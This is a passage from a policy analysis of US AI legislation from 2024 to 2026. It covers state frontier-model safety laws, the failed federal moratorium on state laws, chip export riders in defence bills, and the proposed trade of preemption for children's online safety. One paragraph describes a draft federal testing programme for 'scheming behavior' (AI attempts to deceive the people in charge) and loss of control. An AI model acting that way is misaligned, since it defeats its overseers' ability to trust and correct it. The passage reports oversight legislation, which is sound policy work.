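Legislators in these states had many other goals for AI but mostly pursued them in separate bills. In September 2024, before he decided on SB 1047, Newsom signed laws on election deepfakes and on disclosing developers' training data. His message vetoing SB 1047 cited more than a dozen new laws on "specific, known risks" as evidence that he was willing to regulate AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a similar number of separate AI bills that reached him in 2025.

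Because the legislature passed separate AI bills, Newsom could sign some and veto others. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed a bill on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, and vetoed a stricter one on children's use of them. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill whole. If SB 53 had contained the stricter chatbot rules, Newsom would have had to accept them or veto the safety duties too. He might have accepted them, but the safety duties would have depended on his view of how to regulate children's use of chatbots.

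The split also kept legal challenges separate. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the 2024 laws on election deepfakes, one of them because it conflicted with section 230, which Congress had passed as part of the Telecommunications Act to protect websites. SB 53 was not involved. Bundling could have drawn the safety duties into the case, but it would not necessarily have endangered them, because a court can usually strike down one part of a law and leave the rest.

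Illinois senators introduced SB 315 as one of eight bills, each with its own vote. New York instead put other AI goals in its budget, which the state had to pass. Gounardes sponsored both the RAISE Act, which was enacted as a narrow bill, and rules to protect children on social media and gaming platforms. According to Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York*, Hochul included those rules in the budget, along with limits on minors' access to AI companions.

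Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, is a broad law that covers automated decisions in employment, AI companions, job training and a scheme for testing new products under relaxed rules. It took three years of debate, and a veto threat had helped stop an earlier version in 2024. According to Duball and White, the frontier-model part requires developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to keep company leaders informed. This is much less than the narrow laws require. The bill's breadth may not be the reason, since its sponsors may never have wanted a full safety law.

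### Do single-subject rules explain the narrow bills?

In "Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process" (2006), the American law professor Michael Gilbert argued that courts had never found a workable definition of a "subject", despite thousands of cases. He also argued that the rules should target riders more than logrolls, since a rider is attached to a bill that would have passed without it.

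Gilbert's "Does Law Matter?" (2011) found that both the law and their politics influenced how state judges voted in single-subject cases. Legislators therefore can't ignore the single-subject rule or easily predict how a court will apply it. Illinois legislators have particular reason to be careful because in 1997 the state's supreme court struck down a law that combined matters as different as notification about sex offenders and a fee on fuel.

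The single-subject rule probably made only a modest difference to the AI laws. California has the rule but still combined safety duties with a public computing cluster. New York's rule does not cover general laws like the RAISE Act, but the act's sponsors kept it narrow anyway. Other examples are more consistent with the rule having an effect. Connecticut has no single-subject rule and passed a broad AI law, and New York could put children's online safety in its budget. The rule governs a bill's contents but not its origins, so Illinois senators could still turn a loan bill into an AI law.

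### Majorities and governors

Unlike the US Senate, these legislatures do not need 60% of their members to end a debate, but the California and Illinois bills would have met that standard. The lowest share in any of the final votes was SB 1047's in the Assembly, where it won 48 of 80 seats, exactly 60%. The size of the Democratic majorities mattered more. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats or more in every chamber, so sponsors could pass a bill without Republicans and did not need to win Republican votes by adding clauses on other subjects.

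The governor usually decided the outcome. Overriding Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Newsom and Hochul wanted lighter duties rather than unrelated clauses, and sponsors of a narrow bill had little else to trade, so they weakened the safety measure to get it signed. A broader bill might have let them give up something else, although a governor who objected to the release ban would probably not have signed in exchange for a smaller computing cluster.

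Narrow bills passed in these states in weakened form, and one party controlled the legislature and the governor's office in each. SB 1047 was nearly as narrow as SB 53 but failed, which suggests that the strength of the duties mattered more than the number of subjects. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but backed SB 315 in 2026, when California and New York had already imposed most of the same duties. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard. A company that must already comply in two states loses little from a third law with the same definitions.

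The Illinois vote is some evidence that a narrow bill can win support from both parties. The Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored SB 315, and nobody in the House voted against it. But Illinois Republicans could not have blocked the bill, so they had less to gain from holding out for concessions than a minority in the US Senate would.

It is too early to judge how long these laws will last. California's has been in force for less than a year, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could also override all three by preempting state AI laws, which some of its members have been trying to do since 2025.

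## AI provisions attached to US budget and defence bills, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, the AI measures that have come closest to passing Congress have mostly been part of bills on other subjects, chiefly the 2025 tax package and the annual defence bill. Some were meant to reduce the dangers of AI, but the best-known measure would have stopped the states from doing so.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

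In May 2025, House Republicans put their moratorium on state AI laws into a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems (*Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*). The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems, as quoted by DLA Piper. Late changes exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. That exemption would not have helped the frontier AI laws, which rely on civil penalties.

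The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it, then said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would oppose the bill if the clause stayed. If she had voted no, the package would have failed by one vote.

In the Senate, the clause had to have a real budget effect to satisfy the Byrd rule. According to Lawfare, the House version would have difficulty meeting that test. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised that a higher federal minimum wage did not meet it, even though the increase would have substantially changed federal spending and revenue, and the link between state AI laws and the budget was much weaker.

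Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, to which the bill added $500 million. The parliamentarian accepted this version. *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) called the decision a surprise.

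Cruz then revised the text again, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only the new $500 million was at stake. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also thought AI companies could sue to block state laws, which would have made the condition work much like a ban in any state that took the money. Federal officials had allotted California about $1.9 billion from the programme, so the state had far more at stake if Arnold and Bullock were right.

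### What the moratorium would have done to state risk laws

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned that both versions would curb laws on the most advanced models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act. No state had such a law in force at the time; California, New York and Illinois enacted theirs later.

The moratorium would have worked mainly by discouraging legislators from finishing bills. California could still have enacted SB 53, but under the House text it could not have enforced the law until 2035. Few legislators would have spent a year negotiating with AI companies over duties that nobody could enforce for a decade, and the companies would have had little reason to negotiate. The bill did not replace the state safety duties with federal ones.

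### The compromise and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's main critics in her party. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June 2025 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and let states keep laws on matters such as children's online safety and artists' voices, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

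The compromise had no exemption for laws against catastrophic risk. Cruz needed the vote of a senator who championed protections for children and musicians, but nobody with similar bargaining power seems to have made protecting laws against catastrophic risk a condition of support. Logrolling theory would predict this outcome for a measure whose benefits are spread thinly over everyone.

LawAI, where Arnold and Bullock work, thought even the exemptions Blackburn had won would probably fail to protect laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material, because those laws would also have to pass the burden test. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) called the new text "a clever Trojan horse". More than 130 organisations made a similar objection in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the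 Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal. It pointed out that the moratorium already exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on civil rights, deceptive practices and product recalls, and that the compromise only named more examples. This exemption would have done little for a law like the RAISE Act, which applies only to AI developers.

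Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day after announcing it. She objected that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass federal protections first, including KOSA, the children's online safety bill. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said President Trump had called the deal "terrific", according to Sentinel Colorado.

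Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. Removing the clause took a simple majority, and an amendment fails on a tie. The 47 Democrats and their allies, plus three Republicans who had publicly opposed the moratorium (Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Susan Collins), made 50 votes. On that rough count, Blackburn was the 51st vote and may well have decided the outcome, though Cruz's claim that the compromise would have "passed easily" with her support looks overstated.

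The moratorium's other opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the committee. These officials were defending their own powers, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as partisan.

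Losing the moratorium did not endanger the tax package, which the Senate passed later the same day. The moratorium's supporters wanted the tax cuts more, so they could not credibly threaten to block the package over it. The House Republicans who had defended clean-energy credits were in the same position.

### Preemption and chip sales in the 2026 defence bill

House leaders tried again that autumn, this time with the defence bill for fiscal 2026, and Trump backed the idea. The Byrd rule did not apply to the defence bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. The attorneys general objected again. In early December, according to Webull, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the plan to replace state AI rules with a federal standard lacked the votes. The final bill left it out.

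Negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which had nearly the opposite politics. It would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, lobbied against it, and so did the White House, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported. Microsoft and Amazon, which would have gained priority over Chinese buyers, supported it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. AI safety advocates also supported it.

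The White House thus failed to get one clause into the defence bill but kept another out. Keeping a clause out is usually easier, because a few senior members settle the final text in private and normally ask the leaders of the committees with jurisdiction over a rider to approve it. Sponsors need all of these people to agree, so a lobbyist who wants a clause removed may need to persuade only one of them.

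### Studies and committees that became law

Defence bills have carried small measures on catastrophic risk with little opposition. The first was the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2023. Its sponsors were Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who later tried to save the chemical-security programme. They had first proposed a standing committee of federal agencies on the subject, but the enacted text gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

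Those agencies had a year to report to Congress on risks that could set back or end human civilisation, and they must report again every ten years. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal disaster plans and then test it in an exercise.

The research organisation RAND prepared the first report for the two agencies and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, about ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet strikes, and supervolcanoes, and concludes that the overall risk has been rising. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the strategy or held the exercise. The act does not require anyone to respond to the findings. Assessments follow a ten-year cycle, which is far too slow for AI, and the next is not due until the 2030s.

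The fiscal 2026 defence bill lost both preemption and the GAIN AI Act but set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The law required the department to form the committee by 1 April 2026 and have it examine how AI might develop, up to systems that match people at most tasks, and how the military should adopt and oversee them. The committee has no authority over the companies that build the models. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, so there is no report to assess yet, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

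| Measure | Vehicle | Whom it would bind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk assessment | Defence bill, fiscal 2023 | DHS and FEMA | Enacted |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Budget bill, 2025 | States | Removed by the Senate |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | States | Left out |
| GAIN AI Act | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | Chipmakers | Left out |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon | Enacted |
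| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | American investors | Enacted |

In this small set of cases, studies and committees drew little lobbying against them and passed easily, while limits on states and new duties on companies met opponents able to block them. But sponsors choose what to attach, and they may have chosen studies because they expected anything stronger to fail, so these cases can't show how a safety duty would have fared in a defence bill.

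The investment limits are an exception. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and some other technologies. Treasury rules had covered much of this investment since January 2025, so investors had less to lose from a law than chipmakers would have had from the GAIN AI Act.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Three bills address exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and other "countries of concern". It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips end up. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying China with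 chip-making machines.

These are catastrophic-risk provisions only in a loose sense. Their sponsors talk mostly about China's military and economic strength, and none of the three requires a developer to make a model safer. But many AI safety advocates want them because they limit who can train the most powerful models and would help governments locate the chips this requires.

In July 2026 Senate leaders put all three into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders of the committee in charge propose to their own bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who champions the measures, noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three with bipartisan support. The House defence bill did not contain them. That month Democrats blocked debate on the Senate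 bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, so even a must-pass bill could stall for reasons unrelated to its riders.

The chip bills were among many measures proposed for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists measures on organised shoplifting and the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The House bill would also extend until 2035 the cyber information-sharing law whose renewal Rand Paul has been holding up in the Senate. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two amendments on children's safety and sexual abuse. The DEFIANCE Act concerns sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, and the STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. According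 to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, both amendments still had to be brought to the Senate floor and then win a vote.

Amending the bill on the Senate floor did not look promising. As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. When leaders negotiate the final text without a full Senate debate, a senator who has only filed an amendment depends on them to include it.

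Others wanted fewer additions. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in a column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, for a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. A "clean" bill in principle has no riders, but people who ask for one usually object to a particular one. The Chamber praised several additions unrelated to defence and asked Congress to delete a limit on share buybacks by military contractors.

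The White House had taken no public position on the chip bills by mid-July, although it had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act the year before. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were pressing the administration to have the provisions removed or softened. Then a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China changed the politics. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on chip exports, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the scandal. A rule can reduce pressure on Congress to act, but a later administration can withdraw it without a vote.

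By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three chip bills in the final defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The last approval needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Scott had not backed the measures before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Leaders had not yet published the text, and clauses can be dropped at this stage, as the GAIN AI Act was.

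### Why the chip controls got further

If the agreement holds, Congress will have passed rules that the world's best-known chip company spent heavily to stop. That would show that organised opposition does not always defeat a rider that binds companies, and the contrast with 2025 suggests some reasons why.

The scandal is the obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one, since Senate leaders had already taken up the three bills in July. On the day Scott gave his approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Republicans challenged him as sharply as Democrats did, even though Trump had publicly supported him. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript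 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In Kingdon's terms, a problem had arisen when finished proposals and a bill moving through Congress were already available.

Nvidia also had less to lose. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and the government already forbade Blackwell sales there. The AI Overwatch Act's ban would turn that policy into law, so its immediate effect would be to stop the president from relaxing it. At the hearing, Huang seemed to accept the legislation, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

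The measures also fit a defence bill better than preemption did. Members who want to look tough on China can explain a chip ban to voters in a sentence, and the ban doesn't take power away from governors.

Opponents still won changes. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the version a House committee approved in January banned Blackwell sales for at least two years. The Senate version cut the ban to 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, could service restricted equipment in China with American permission instead of being banned outright. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

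The Chip Security Act seems to have lost some urgency too. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, compared the original bill of May 2025 with the version that the House committee passed in March and found that the later version has longer deadlines. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy that requirement, but Rehman objects that a smuggler with notice of an audit could move the evidence first. The department could still choose something stricter, such as electronic location checks.

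Congress's new power over licences may also prove weak. If it works like the arms-sales procedure the House committee modelled it on, both chambers would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way.

Vetoing the defence bill itself would be a much bigger step. Trump vetoed the one for fiscal 2021, partly because it did not repeal section 230, the liability shield for websites, and Congress overrode him within days. If he signs this bill before the end of 2026, the Blackwell ban's 18-month minimum will end in mid-2028, a date that both Nvidia's lobbyists and the ban's supporters can prepare for.

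## The 2026 offer to trade state AI laws for children's online safety

Negotiators left preemption out of the fiscal 2026 defence bill in early December 2025. In an executive order signed on 11 December, President Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, as the privacy group EPIC was still arguing a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump therefore also asked his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state rules.

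As Duball reports in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, the advisers were supposed to leave alone state laws on children's online safety and "other topics as shall be determined" under the order. The order did not name laws against catastrophic risk.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations, which covered children's safety, effects on communities such as higher electricity bills, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, workforce training and preemption. They did not cover catastrophic risk. In the closest item, the White House asked Congress to make sure that national-security agencies could understand the most capable models, which would place no duty on developers. The White House also wanted to stop states from regulating the development of AI, and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. A law along these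 lines would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California and New York without replacing their safety duties.

### Blackburn's 291-page draft

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, had released her own discussion draft two days earlier. The draft, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is divided into 17 titles.

| Title | Subject | What the draft would do |
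|---|---|---|
| I | Chatbots | Make developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users |
| II | Jobs | Make listed companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs and hiring every quarter |
| III | Section 230 | Repeal the liability shield for websites |
| IV | Children online | Enact KOSA, and let users see feeds that no algorithm has tailored to them |
| V | AI companions | Ban minors from using them and require age checks |
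| VI | Advanced AI | Create a compulsory federal testing programme |
| VII | Liability | Let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings |
| VIII | Political bias | Require outside audits for discrimination, including by political affiliation |
| IX–X | Research | Support voluntary standards, test facilities and shared computing for researchers |
| XI | Data centres | Protect other customers from their electricity costs |
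| XII | Likeness | Enact the NO FAKES Act, which gives people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance |
| XIII–XV | Copyright | Open training records to subpoena, label AI content and rule out fair use as a defence for unlicensed training |
| XVI | Government purchases | Limit agencies to language models that meet tests such as "ideological neutrality" |
| XVII | Preemption | Preserve "generally applicable" state laws |

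Much of the draft came from existing bills, several of which had Democratic authors. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was Blackburn's partner on KOSA and had written the GUARD Act, the source of Title V, with the Republican Josh Hawley. Dick Durbin and Hawley had written the AI LEAD Act, which became Title VII. Maria Cantwell had led the bill behind Title XIV. Combining their bills gave each of these senators something to gain from the package, an approach Senate leaders had also used with public-lands bills.

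The draft was less attractive to the White House and the AI industry. Title XV would have settled the copyright dispute against developers, but the White House believed training on copyrighted works was legal and wanted the courts to decide. Duball quotes Calli Schroder, a lawyer at EPIC, as saying the draft "suffers from trying to appeal to both the president" and people worried about AI's harms.

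The draft would have preempted fairly little, although its name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Duball that state requirements for bias audits and transparency would probably survive. The general preemption clause lists only what the act would not preempt, and the testing title has no preemption clause. State frontier AI laws would therefore probably have survived too, unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal programme.

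### Compulsory testing in Title VI

Title VI takes up about 11 of the draft's 291 pages. Its wording closely follows, without attribution, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Title VI would have been stricter than any of the state laws.

The title covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as the state laws. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would set up a programme to test these systems for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior" (attempts to deceive the people in charge). Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the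 numbers that determine how a model behaves).

The main enforcement clause prohibits deploying "an advanced artificial intelligence system" but exempts developers that meet those two duties. The penalty for a violation would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day", whereas California caps the penalty at $1 million for a whole violation.

However, Blackburn's text does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer would receive a report on the risks officials found and could then release the model anyway. Unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, Title VI would have banned releases only by companies that refused to cooperate. Officials would at least have known about a danger before the public had access to the model, and in an emergency Congress or the president might have acted on the report.

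Some definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that replied in the wrong language could count. Adverse incidents also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". Officials could have spent much of their time on harms far short of catastrophe, a problem Canada's AI bill shared.

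Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring computer hardware. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and Title VI provides no money. It would therefore have been vulnerable to a blocked renewal and a budget request of zero, both of which American chemical-safety measures have faced. The computing threshold would also have been harder to update than the EU's, because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

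Leong objected most strongly to the demand for code, data and weights. She said no American regulator, even in defence or pharmaceuticals, had ever made companies surrender all their intellectual property on demand as a condition of operating. The draft answers part of her objection by limiting requests to what the programme needs, but the energy secretary would decide what it needs. Title VI sets no security standard for storing the material, and a theft of the government's copy could create the kind of danger the programme is meant to prevent.

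Title VII could also have discouraged dangerous releases, because a developer that failed to take reasonable care over a model's design would have owed damages to the people it harmed. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what even a very large company could pay.

### What the June package contained

In early June 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the White House was negotiating a smaller package with Blackburn, in which it would support her priorities and she would accept preemption of some state AI laws. Her spokesperson listed the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age-verification requirements, and said the deal was not "blanket pre-emption". Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, added the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to check users'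 ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps.

None of these accounts mentions compulsory testing or any other catastrophic-risk clause. That omission is the only evidence of what happened to Title VI, and it is weak because journalists had paid the title little attention even in March, when it was certainly in the draft. Duball's article on the full text dealt mainly with children and copyright, and mentioned the testing duty only when reporting Leong's objection. The spokesperson's list is slightly better evidence because it came from the sponsor's office, but she had good reason to mention the most popular parts first.

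If the negotiators did drop Title VI, it was probably because Trump had just signed another executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Compulsory testing, with fines of $1 million a day, would have contradicted that order, then only days old. Blackburn had publicly refused to give up KOSA's duty of care, but there is no report that anyone in the talks insisted on keeping the testing requirement. Her 2025 compromise with Cruz had also left out laws against catastrophic risk.

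The effect on state risk laws depended on how far preemption would go. Blackburn's office called it "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Under the most natural reading, states would lose power only over subjects that the federal package covered. If catastrophic risk was not one of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have survived, and dropping Title VI would have protected them at the expense of a federal testing programme. A broader clause, closer to the White House's March framework, would have removed the state laws as well. Axios reported that factions in the White House disagreed about how far preemption should go.

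The length of the proposed preemption is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, puts it at three years, citing Axios. But Axios reports that figure for a separate House proposal, the Great American AI Act, and mentions no time limit for Blackburn's package.

### Who wanted the trade and who resisted

Preemption had failed twice in 2025, and Republicans were still seven short of 60 in the Senate, so the White House needed Democratic votes. KOSA seemed a good way to win them. In July 2024 the Senate had passed it, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3, and the version introduced in 2025 had 76 co-sponsors. Two of the three senators who opposed it in 2024, Mike Lee and Rand Paul, were Republicans. If both had voted no again, the package would have needed nine Democrats.

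But those numbers measured support for KOSA without preemption. Blumenthal, its leading Democratic sponsor, said "Preemption should not be a part of it, period", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. Cantwell saw no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy". Other Democrats were likely to follow the Democrats who cared most about KOSA on the subject, so without their support the package could have lost many more votes than theirs.

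Blackburn had her own reason to bargain. She was running for governor of Tennessee, so 2026 might be her last chance to pass a bill she had promoted for years. The White House needed her too. An unnamed conservative leader, who expressed reservations about the preemption, told Mitchell that the deal was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of a populist revolt against AI.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, dropped its long-standing opposition to KOSA in mid-June. Apple, Microsoft, Snap and others already supported the bill. The campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*, pointed out that reports had just linked KOSA to preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, and that Meta had lobbied for both. The app-store bill would shift much of the work of checking ages from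 Meta to Apple and Google. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* suggested another motive, since social media companies had recently lost cases over harm to children. Both groups are hostile to Meta, and neither can prove why it changed its position. But the timing fits the idea that a company will accept a duty it dislikes in exchange for a larger benefit.

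Many parents' and children's groups supported KOSA but opposed giving up state AI laws to get it. State laws were often the only protection families had, and a federal law that overrode them might be weaker. The Tech Oversight Project complained that negotiators had shut out parents whose children had died or suffered harm online and were using KOSA as a "bargaining chip". Forty state attorneys general had asked the House to adopt the Senate's duty of care while leaving states free to go further, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. Preemption would have removed some of the powers they wanted to keep.

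Free-speech advocates objected to KOSA, which the White House was offering in return for preemption. They argued that companies would remove lawful posts to avoid being sued, and that age checks would force adults to identify themselves. The James Madison Institute had wanted relief from state AI rules, but called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" and urged the administration to abandon the deal. Combining KOSA with preemption therefore lost some supporters of each.

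### The House bill and the duty of care

House Republicans had their own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee had narrowly approved an early version in March. Its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, then reached a deal with the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes because the Republican majority was so small and technology companies might lobby against the bill.

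The final version combined 14 existing proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). They included a children's privacy bill, parental controls for games, rules for AI chatbots and a House version of KOSA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026) that lawmakers were advancing them all at once instead of debating each on its merits.

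The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill needed 256 votes. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who voted yes despite some objections, called the bill "on balance an improvement" in Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

The House and Senate bills each contained a Kids Online Safety Act, but the two versions imposed different duties. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the Senate version would require platforms to take care to prevent harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception.

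Suppose a video app's endless feed keeps a 14-year-old awake most nights. Under the Senate version, officials could argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care in designing the feed. The House version does not list compulsive use as a harm, so a company with good policies on drugs and exploitation could comply without changing the feed. Negotiators combining the two texts would still have to decide whether following the required policies was enough. Companies preferred the House standard, which an industry source described to Roll Call as more familiar.

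Senate sponsors rejected the House bill at once, calling it a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Children's groups were divided. Fifteen children's and medical groups had backed the bill before the vote, and Fairplay (2026), an advocacy group that wanted the duty of care, welcomed its passage as a step towards one. More than 100 other groups had asked the committee to abandon its approach.

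Cantwell and Pallone also disagreed about what the KIDS Act would do to state law. Cantwell said it would have blocked the recent lawsuits against social media companies, while Pallone said it was written to let states pass and enforce stronger laws. Both could be right, because a bill that lets states pass stronger laws might still block lawsuits under older ones. *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum*, from the law firm Brooks Pierce, describes the bill as broadly displacing state laws, but it may be referring to the version before Guthrie and Pallone narrowed the bill.

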